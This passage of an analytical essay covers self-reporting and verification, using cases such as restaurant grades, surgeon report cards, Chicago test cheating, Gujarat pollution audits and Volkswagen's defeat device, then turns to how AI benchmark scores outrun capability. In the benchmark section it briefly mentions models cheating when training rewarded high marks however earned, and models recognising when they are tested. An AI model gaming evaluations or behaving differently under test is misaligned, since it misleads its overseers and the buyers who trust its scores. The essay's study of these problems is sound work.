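The principal would benefit from learning either metric, but the agent will reveal only one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a university might tell a government funder how many students from poor families it admits, which shows that its costs are high, but not how much it expects in private donations. They also find that an agent may prefer to reveal a metric with random noise added, and that both sides can be better off than if the agent concealed it entirely. An evaluator who accepts only precise figures may therefore receive no report.

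The result is about metrics of difficulty, and it applies most directly to parties who want higher pay or more lenient targets. It doesn't cover a developer who wants to show that a model is good in order to sell it. But an evaluator who asks developers which tests to use should expect some of the same bias, since the developers know best which tests would make them look bad.

### When readers are too trusting

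All the calculations so far assume that readers ask why somebody has kept quiet. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in the laboratory with a simple game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act. The experimenters also asked the players what they believed.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, so unravelling was only partial. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions. This suggests that they were exploiting receivers' trust rather than simply misunderstanding the game.

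We can estimate how much difference trusting readers make in the earlier case where every party has a result and publishing is free. Suppose a share n of readers take silence to mean average quality, 0.5, while the others correctly expect t/2. If a party's earnings depend on the average expectation, the threshold t satisfies t = n × 0.5 + (1 − n) × t/2, so t = n/(1 + n). If a quarter of readers are trusting, the worst fifth of results stay hidden. If half are, the worst third do. Unlike the readers in Dye's model, trusting readers are wrong on average, and the parties with bad results profit at their expense.

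Jin and colleagues found that receivers showed too little scepticism "in the absence of repeated feedback", so players who keep learning what the sender withheld might well become more suspicious. People who buy on published scores rarely get that feedback, because nobody tells them afterwards what the unpublished scores were. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". One way to do this would be a standard form that lists the usual tests and prints "not reported" beside any result that is missing.

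### An experiment with partly disclosed AI quality

Readers may also see a true number that covers only part of what they care about. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people cope with this. The study recruited 330 participants online, and each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins.

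Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, the economists' word for products with hidden defects. A good system answered correctly about 90 per cent of the time, and a lemon about 15 per cent. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons, whose weakness was poor training data. Another group, with nine lemons, saw both accuracy and data quality, which was enough to identify the good system with certainty.

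| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a system with a high label is a lemon | Extra coins per task, out of a possible 300, from seeing labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 36.4 |
| 6 | 1 in 3 | 23.8 |
| 9 | 3 in 4 | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

The labels did not change how often people used the AI systems, but people who saw labels earned more because they chose better systems. When labels were shown, earnings were only slightly lower with six lemons than with three, so an incomplete number can be well worth publishing. With nine lemons, the same labels were nearly useless. Someone who picked only systems with high labels would have been correct about a third of the time, whereas Erlei and colleagues assumed, from earlier studies, that people are correct 55 per cent of the time on their own. Many participants in the nine-lemon group still used the systems. They could have worked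 out the danger by counting the low labels, since the instructions included the share of lemons that had high labels.

Full disclosure raised earnings by 91.4 coins per task compared with no disclosure, but participants who could see exactly which system was good still delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions to it. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected to earn by always using it. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

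The experiment tested only buyers, and the experimenters fixed the share of lemons with high labels at one third. In a real market, makers of lemons would have a strong incentive to raise their systems' accuracy scores. If they all succeeded, every system would carry a high label and buyers could learn nothing from the labels. The table therefore shows the gains a partial metric can produce when nobody is gaming it.

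### When the published number may be false

When checking reports for lies costs money, the reader has to decide which ones to check. The economist Robert Townsend studied this problem, known as costly state verification, in 1979. In his model, an investor finances a project, and only the person who runs it sees how much it earns unless the investor pays for an inspection.

If inspections follow a fixed rule, the best contract looks much like an ordinary loan. If a borrower owes 40 and pays it, the investor does not inspect. If he claims that the project earned less than 40, the investor pays to inspect the books and takes everything the project earned. A borrower whose project earned 70 has no reason to claim that it earned 30, because the investor would find and take all 70.

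In general, the reports to check are those that would benefit the measured party if they were false. For a borrower, these are reports of low earnings. For a developer, they are high scores on a benchmark of usefulness and low scores on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help somebody cause serious harm. A developer's report that its model can do dangerous things needs less checking, because it is an awkward admission. The rule saves less money here than in lending, because most borrowers repay and need no inspection, whereas most of the scores that developers choose to announce are flattering and so need checking.

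A reader need not check every flattering report if a penalty follows when a check exposes a lie. Let g be the gain from a false report, q the chance that somebody detects it, and F the penalty. On average a false report costs its author q × F, so misreporting pays when

g > q × F

If a party gains 10 from a false report and the penalty for being caught is 50, the chance of detection must reach 20 per cent to remove the expected profit. At 10 per cent, the expected penalty is 5, so the party still gains 5 on average.

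The required figure changes with the details:

- If detection also wipes out the gain, the party keeps 10 only when it escapes, and a detection rate of one in six is enough.
- Detection requires that somebody checks and that the check works. If an inspector recognises only half of the false reports he examines, he must examine 40 per cent of them to detect 20 per cent.
- If more buyers start to follow the metric and the gain doubles to 20, detection must reach 40 per cent. This is one reason to expect, as Campbell did, that a number becomes less trustworthy as more depends on it.
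- A penalty cannot exceed what the party is able to pay. If that is only 8, even certain detection will not deter a gain of 10.

The condition assumes that the measured party decides whether to lie by calculation alone. Many people won't lie for a small profit. Others lie because they are sure nobody will catch them, so deterrence depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. Inspection is also hard to keep up, because when it works, inspectors find nothing, and whoever pays them will be tempted to stop. The penalty also applies only to false statements. A developer that publishes three true scores and withholds seven has not lied, so deterring such omissions requires a duty to publish.

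### What keeps self-reports informative

Repeated dealings can deter false reports much as a fine does. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) starts from a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers earn more than their costs on each future sale and keep quality high to avoid losing those profits. The lost profits take the place of F in the deterrence condition. If they are worth 50 and customers discover one false report in five, a seller expects to lose 10 by lying, so a gain of 10 is just too small to justify it. This threat works only if customers eventually discover the lie, so it protects experience qualities much better than credence qualities. It also fails to deter a company that expects to run out of money before its customers find out.

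When claims are easy to check, misreporting is more likely to be detected and honest parties can prove what they say. How easily a claim can be checked depends a lot on its wording. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A developer's score on a public benchmark is more like the diamond's weight if the developer also publishes its harness, so that others can repeat the run. Without the harness, somebody who gets a lower score can't tell whether the developer lied or used better prompts.

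When readers are sceptical of missing results, a measured party loses by withholding results even for honest reasons, and gains nothing by withholding them to deceive. Not every reader has to be sceptical for this to help. By the formula above, reducing the share of trusting readers from a half to a tenth reduces the share of hidden results from a third to about an eleventh. A few large customers who refuse to buy without a full set of results could have a similar effect, because the measured party cares about how much money its customers spend rather than how many of them there are.

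Liability can work even where nobody can verify quality itself. In Grossman's example, it is hard to describe or later prove how well a manufacturer has built a car, but easy to see that the car has broken down. If bad cars break down more often, a full warranty costs their makers more than it costs the makers of good cars. In Grossman's model, buyers who see anything less than a full warranty conclude that the seller is trying to mislead them, so sellers offer full warranties. This result assumes that only the seller affects the chance of a breakdown. A language model's failures also depend on what customers ask it and what software they connect it to, so a developer that offers only a limited warranty may have a bad model or may just be wary of careless customers.

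## What happened when hospitals, schools and manufacturers reported on themselves?

If the theory is right, a published number should become less reliable as the measured party does more of the measuring. Six well-studied cases give a rough test of this. They range from restaurants that county inspectors graded to a car maker that ran its own certification tests.

| Case | Who took the measurement | Who received or displayed it | How outsiders found a gap |
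|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurants | County inspectors | Customers, on a card in the window | The pattern of scores |
| Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania | Hospitals, under state rules | The public, in state reports | Insurance records of all heart patients |
| English health targets | Hospitals and ambulance services | The public, in government ratings | Audits, patient surveys and the pattern of response times |
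| Chicago school tests | Teachers gave the test and the district marked it | Parents and the district | Statistics, then retests |
| Factories in Gujarat | Auditors whom the factories hired | The state regulator | Independent repeat measurements |
| Volkswagen diesels | The manufacturer | Regulators and buyers | Measurements on the road |

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display their hygiene inspection results, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but customers had not seen the scores. Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, and a restaurant that scored below 70 had to display the number. Cities within the county could decide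 whether to require display, and most required it within a year.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined inspection scores with restaurants' sales-tax records and with hospital admissions. Before the change, the average score was about 75, and by the end of 1998 it was about 90. Most of that rise probably came from two revisions to the county's scoring rules rather than from cleaner kitchens. The first, in July 1997, removed the inspector's overall impression from the score and added about 8 points. The second, in March 1998, added 2.3. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points, or 5.3 per cent, to compulsory display of the cards. Simply comparing the averages would have overestimated that effect more than threefold.

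Some of those 4.4 points may also reflect inspectors' generosity. Scores formed a smooth curve before the cards, but afterwards they clustered at exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie think it more plausible that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short than that restaurants cleaned just enough to earn an A. Inspectors may feel bad about driving away a restaurant's customers even if they gain nothing from its sales.

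The cards gave restaurants a reason to improve. Before 1998, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no visible effect on its revenue. When display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A (nearly 15,000 dollars a year for an average restaurant) and by only 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C.

Where restaurants could choose whether to display their grade cards, inspection scores rose by 3.3 points, almost as much as where display was compulsory. Unravelling could explain this, though Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may have been preparing for a compulsory rule. Customers in those places did not treat a missing card as bad news. Revenue did not differ significantly between restaurants with an A and those with a lower grade or no card on show, and Jin and Leslie suggest that customers assumed the inspector had not visited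 yet. Dye's model describes the same confusion between a bad result and no result.

In 1998 hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. After further adjustments, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards had cut these admissions by 20 per cent, the study's most famous finding. They also argued that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so kitchens must have improved.

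Sixteen years later Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the 20 per cent figure but showed that it did not hold up under further tests. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California before the cards were introduced, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling from a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect. The original model had also assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Without that assumption, and with Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

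Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced when compared with central and northern California, but conceded that it was insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Given that concession, I think the hospital data cannot support a figure of 20 per cent. The data also can't show that the cards failed, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions, and Ho and colleagues found that better designs lack the power to detect even a substantial effect. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

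Evidence from New York City gives some support for grading restaurants. According to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg found that Salmonella infections fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after the city introduced letter grades. This study also compares one city with its surrounding area, so a badly timed outbreak could have skewed the result.

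### Report cards on heart surgeons

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. A death is hard to misreport, but the states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, and the hospitals supplied that information. Surgeons also chose whom to operate on.

New York's adjusted death rate for bypass patients fell by about 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992. In 1995 Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld pointed out that the share of these patients whom hospitals recorded as having chronic lung disease had more than doubled in the first two of those years. Recording more illness lowers the adjusted death rate even if just as many patients die.

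Surgeons can also lower their published death rate by choosing their patients. Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients. Ninety have a 2 per cent risk of dying in the operation. The other ten have a 20 per cent risk with surgery and a 30 per cent risk without it. If the surgeon operates on everybody, 3.8 patients die on average, a rate of 3.8 per cent. If the surgeon turns the ten away, the published rate falls to 2 per cent, but average deaths among all 100 patients rise to 4.8. Perfect risk adjustment would remove the incentive to turn them away, because it would fully account for their higher risk. A surgeon who doubts the adjustment still has a reason to refuse them.

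Studying only bypass patients can't show whether surgeons turn patients away, because those turned away are missing from the data. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, instead used national records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. They followed heart attack patients, whom surgeons do not select, as well as bypass patients, and compared the two states that had report cards with others that had none.

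*Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that the cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals. More of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them. But hospitals also gave severely ill patients fewer bypasses and used less effective treatments that the cards didn't cover. On balance, treatment used more resources and health outcomes were worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the cards reduced welfare "at least in the short run". The long-run effect could be better, because surgeons might come to trust the cards' risk adjustment and states can improve it.

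The published figure counted real deaths and came from a state agency, but publishing it may still have led to deaths. This is the clearest case here of a reward making quality worse.

### Waiting times and ambulances in England

Around 2000 the British government set numerical targets for English hospitals and ambulance services. From 2001 it rated each organisation from zero to three stars, mostly on those targets, and managers of the worst performers risked losing their jobs. In a 2006 study, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood called this system "targets and terror". The organisations recorded their own waiting and response times.

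Waiting times did fall. In 2000 tens of thousands of people in England had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, and within about four years almost nobody was. Extra health service funding in the same period might explain some of the fall, so Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service and rising budgets but did not adopt the same targets and sanctions. They concluded that the targets had shortened waits. They also looked for the damage that the multitask model predicts, and found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely watched care or that patients left in worse health.

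Bevan and Hood collected evidence of misreporting by ambulance services and hospitals. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In some services, the recorded times clustered just below eight minutes and then dropped off sharply, whereas accurate times should tail off gradually. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. Services also differed greatly in the share of calls they classed as life-threatening. Hospitals reported meeting the four-hour limit in emergency departments for 96 per cent of patients, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey said it had been met. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 19 points.

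At the Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost some or all of their sight over two years as a result. Propper and colleagues did not find this kind of displaced effort, but the two findings are compatible, because a national average can improve while a few hospitals do severe harm, and cancelled or delayed appointments at an eye clinic would barely affect the results of a study of hospital admissions.

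### Cheating on tests in Chicago

Teachers in Chicago's schools handed out the standardised tests and collected the answer sheets, so they had a chance to alter the answers. The stakes rose from 1996, when the district began putting schools with very low reading scores on probation and making pupils who scored below a cut-off repeat the year. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* also mentions merit increases of up to 25,000 dollars for teachers in Californian schools with big gains.

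Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for two traces that a teacher who alters answers would leave.

- *Scores that jump and then fall back.* Changing the answers raises this year's score but teaches nobody anything, so the same pupils do badly the next year under an honest teacher.
- *Odd patterns of answers.* A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of answers on many sheets. Several pupils then have identical answers to a block of questions, or get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

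A gifted teacher can produce a jump in scores, and pupils taught by the same teacher may share mistakes. It is much harder to explain both in the same classroom without cheating. Suppose that, out of 1,000 classrooms, 50 have the most suspicious scores and 50 have the oddest answers. If the two were unrelated, we would expect two or three classrooms to be on both lists. If 40 are on both, chance can't account for most of them.

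Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators happened in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. Their method would miss teachers who varied their changes to pupils' answers or quietly gave pupils extra time. They also found that the frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, and they particularly blamed "bright line rules", which attach large consequences to scoring just above or below a threshold.

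In spring 2002 the district retested more than 100 classrooms to check the statistical method described in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002). The researchers had used the method to help select the classrooms. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms suspected of cheating. Classrooms with equally large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept their gains, as did classrooms the researchers had picked at random. This is good evidence that the method can distinguish cheating from excellent teaching. It also shows that many large gains were genuine.

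### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 a court order has required highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to file a yearly environmental audit with the state regulator. A certified auditor visits three times a year, samples the waste water and boiler smoke, and submits the readings. The auditor is a separate firm, but the factory chooses and pays it. On paper, no auditor may audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator can strike off an auditor who files false readings.

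Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try another arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and a random half of them came under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

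1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

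Near the end the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, without telling the auditors that they might. For dust in boiler smoke, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the two sets of readings looked like this:

| Dust at factories under the old rules | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 19% |
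| Lower | 20% | 22% |

The repeat readings rule out an innocent explanation for the cluster of audit readings just below the limit, which is that factories saved money by cleaning their smoke only as much as the law required. Auditors seem to have written down figures that were legal but not conspicuously good. They did this even for some very clean factories, where taking a proper sample would have cost more than inventing a number. Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of repeat readings were within the limit, compared with about 85 per cent of the readings auditors reported.

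Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, but auditors still put 39 per cent of dust readings in the band just below the limit, where the engineers found 14 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules. This suggests that the rules caused the change, rather than more honest auditors.

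It is harder to tell which of the four rules made audits more accurate, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. Paying for accuracy may have helped, since reported pollution under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when pay began to depend on accuracy. Repeat readings may have helped too. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check there as well. The rules probably also depend on each other. An auditor who receives a better fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately, and one whom the factory still chooses has reason to stay lenient even with some checks. In terms of the deterrence condition, the repeat visits raised the chance of detection and the higher fee raised what an auditor stood to lose.

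Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference came from several factories under the old rules with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11, though they think the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had a record of violations.

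Yet the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the regulator rarely acted on small violations. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reporting led the dirtiest factories to clean up because they were the only ones with much to fear from the regulator's response.

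Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the scheme costs about $1,300 per factory and yields a benefit of $7,300. They observed it for only two years, and warn that the engineers who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. Around three in ten factories filed no audit, with or without the new rules.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

In the United States, car makers carry out most emissions certification tests themselves, and the regulator repeats some of them. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a schedule of speeds known in advance. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognized the test by monitoring the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When the readings matched the official test, the car ran its pollution controls at full strength. Otherwise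 it weakened them. Running the controls at full strength all the time would have meant burning more fuel, wearing out parts sooner or refilling a tank of exhaust-cleaning fluid more often.

An honest laboratory would have obtained the same flattering result, because the readings themselves were accurate. The falsehood lay in what they appeared to describe, a car in ordinary use. Re-checks like those in Gujarat would have failed against this software if the engineers had merely repeated the standard test. (AI models that recognise when somebody is testing them raise a similar difficulty.)

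The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, and engineers at West Virginia University exposed the fraud without looking for it. The council believed that diesels sold in America were clean and wanted to show European regulators what was possible. It commissioned the engineers, who put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them around California in 2013. They also drove one to Seattle and back.

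On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. A Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars passed the tests in the California air regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made it hard to argue that no diesel could.

After the engineers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December it recalled about half a million cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted what the software did in September 2015, only after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The federal Environmental Protection Agency then announced that about 482,000 cars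 in the United States had the software and could emit up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

Volkswagen has since paid more than 30 billion euros in fines, buybacks and settlements. That is probably more than it saved, so the penalty was large enough, but its engineers had reason to think that nobody would ever measure their cars' emissions on the road. Regulators had less excuse for not measuring them, because in 1998 seven makers of truck engines had paid to settle American claims over software that weakened pollution controls on the motorway.

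### What predicted gaming, falsification and improvement

All six cases involved some distortion, even Los Angeles, where the inspectors worked for the county. Most had a sharp threshold, and results clustered around it: scores at 90 in Los Angeles, ambulance times below eight minutes, and dust readings below 150 milligrams. This bunching is useful because outsiders can see it in the published figures alone, but it proves little until someone repeats the measurements.

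Falsification depended on who held the raw record. Ambulance staff controlled how response times were recorded, Chicago's teachers held the answer sheets, Gujarat's auditors wrote down readings that nobody else took, and Volkswagen controlled how the car behaved during the test. Bypass surgeons could not easily hide a death, so they changed which patients they operated on and how they recorded the severity of patients' illness. Making a number harder to falsify may therefore shift the distortion elsewhere, and in New York and Pennsylvania that shift harmed patients more than a false entry might have done.

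The cases give mixed evidence on whether independent measurement leads to better quality. England let hospitals time themselves under heavy pressure, and waits still fell. New York and Pennsylvania published carefully adjusted death rates for surgeons, and sicker patients fared worse. The difference is probably in what people could do to improve the number. Hospitals could shorten a wait by treating the patient sooner, which was what the public wanted, whereas the quickest way for a surgeon to improve a death rate was to refuse the patients most likely to die. In Gujarat, a factory facing an honest auditor had little choice but to clean its waste water, provided that the regulator would otherwise punish it. Who does the measuring seems to determine whether a number is accurate, but whether an accurate number improves quality depends on the easiest honest way to improve that number.

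These cases don't show how common distortion is, because researchers chose most of the settings after suspecting a problem or stumbling on one, and systems with honest reporting are rarely the subject of well-known studies. Chicago provides the best evidence of frequency, since Jacob and Levitt examined classrooms throughout a school system. Most showed no sign of serious cheating, though the method would have missed more careful cheats. In nearly every case, the proof came from a second measurement that the measured party neither controlled nor expected, so a clean record is only weak evidence of honesty where no such measurement exists.

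## How can an AI benchmark score rise more than capability does?

Anybody with access to a model can usually rerun a public benchmark on it, so a reported score is easier to check than factory smoke or diesel exhaust was. A rerun will expose an invented score, but it misses most other problems. If the model was trained on the answers, its score will be inflated again, and a faulty test is faulty no matter who runs it. Capability here means what a model can do on comparable tasks that nobody specially prepared it for, and a score can exceed it by accident or on purpose.

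| What raises the score | How it happens by accident | How a developer could do it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | A web crawler collects pages that quote the test | Train on the test questions |
| Training on the test task | The developer keeps whatever training text improves its usual benchmarks | Write practice questions in one benchmark's format |
| Harness choice | Two testers pick different settings | Try many settings and publish the best score |
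| Faulty tests | The marking program passes incomplete work | Complain only about faults that hurt its own model |
| Cheating by the model | Training rewarded high marks, however the model got them | Notice the cheating and count it as success |
| Access to the test | A company that pays for a benchmark receives the questions | Tune a model to those questions |

Outsiders can rarely tell from a score whether it was inflated by accident or on purpose. This matters little to a buyer, because five undeserved points are equally misleading either way. But honest mistakes in running a test can lower a score as easily as raise it, while a developer that games a test of usefulness only pushes the score up.

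### Questions the model has already seen

Developers collect training text from the web in bulk, and many benchmarks are on the web with their answers. A model trained on those answers may recall one that it could not have worked out.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how scores change when training data contains the test. They trained small language models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as models trained without the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the same models solved almost none of them, because they had memorised solutions word for word and learned no mathematics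 they could apply to other problems.

One copy of the test in this experiment is about 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, so 100 copies made up roughly 2 per cent of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest's. A web crawler is unlikely to collect that many copies by accident. Further training on fresh text also reduced the effect. However, the largest model had only 344 million parameters, and the clean models could solve almost nothing, so there was no real skill for the leaked answers to improve. A leading model might gain more from a few copies.

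Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, found smaller gains that did survive rewording. The experiment went as follows:

1. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks. Each came with an arbitrary label and four possible values, only one of which made the program work. Nothing in the task showed which one.
2. He divided the tasks into two halves and trained two copies of a model, each on the correct values for one half.
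3. He compared the two copies on every task. One had seen the value and the other had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancelled out.

Copies that had not seen the value were right about 25 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. It added nearly as much when Singh paraphrased the task, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when he also changed the names and structure of the data.

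The two results are probably compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a whole solution, which goes wrong as soon as the text departs from the memorised version. Singh's models needed one short fact, which is still useful when somebody rewords the question. Rewording a benchmark is therefore a good check for memorised solutions but a poor one for leaked facts. The effect sizes don't carry over to commercial models, because Singh showed each correct value 64 times in extra training after the main training and chose how strongly that extra training acted. *LeakScale* is also a single-author preprint.

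With commercial models, outsiders mostly have to look for signs that the model was exposed to the benchmark questions. If the developer publishes the training text, they can search it, although an exact search misses paraphrases and translations. They can also ask the model to complete a question from its first few words, or compare how probable it finds the list of questions in published and shuffled orders. A model that never saw the list should not find the published order more probable. These methods test for exposure but don't measure how many points the model gained from it.

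Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a study of two coding benchmarks in which performance differed by 32 to 62.5 per cent between the questions most and least similar to the training data. This gap probably overstates the effect of contamination, because questions that resemble a lot of text on the web may also be more standard and easier.

The two main remedies are to keep the benchmark's questions secret and to keep adding new ones, as LiveCodeBench does with programming problems. Both reduce the chance that a model has seen the questions before it is tested. But secrecy is incomplete when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send the questions there.

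### Practising the kind of question

A developer can keep every test question out of a model's training text and still train it on thousands of similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and say it is not malpractice. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a similar practice, "biased overtraining", as a way to deceive the evaluation. Which description is fairer depends on what the model learns. The higher score is deserved if practice on word problems makes the model better at word problems in general. But a model that practises choosing between options A, B, C and D may score higher on a knowledge test without knowing any more about the subject.

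Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 models that the public can download, and compared those from before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. Larger training runs produce better scores, so the comparison had to allow for size. They fitted this equation:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computing used in pretraining, and c is the level of log C below which models only guess. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing. They then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems, and fitted the equation again.

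| Test | Newer models' lead at first | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

HellaSwag helps to separate the effects of practice from those of contamination. In its usual form, the tester checks which ending the model assigns the highest probability, rather than asking it to pick a letter. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones on that version. A lead appeared when the researchers put the same questions into MMLU's format, and disappeared after the models were given equal practice. If newer models had memorised the questions, they should have led on both versions, so they seem instead to have become better at multiple choice.

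The researchers also produced the gap deliberately. They gave practice to only some of the older models, which then led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the leads newer models had shown. Giving all the models more practice removed these leads.

Models could still have been improving, because the comparison held computing constant while developers kept using more of it. Equal practice can also remove a real advantage from the scores. If only one of two developers has taught its model to solve word problems, customers who use the models as delivered will get better answers from that one, but the adjusted scores would not reflect this. The adjustment suits customers who plan to train a model further for their own purposes, because it shows how well each could perform after training. Outsiders usually can't make this adjustment for the leading commercial models,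 because they can't train those models on material of their own choosing.

### What the harness contributes

The harness, the program that runs a benchmark, seems to matter little on short question-and-answer tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, examined GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Four popular harnesses used different instructions and settings for this test. One model's average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent across different prompts and settings, but varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated an identical set-up. The article also found that developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond match independent runs, which is some evidence that outright misreporting is uncommon on that test.

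The harness matters much more on agentic benchmarks, where a model works through many steps with tools. The scaffold is the part of the harness that gives the model those tools and returns their results. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

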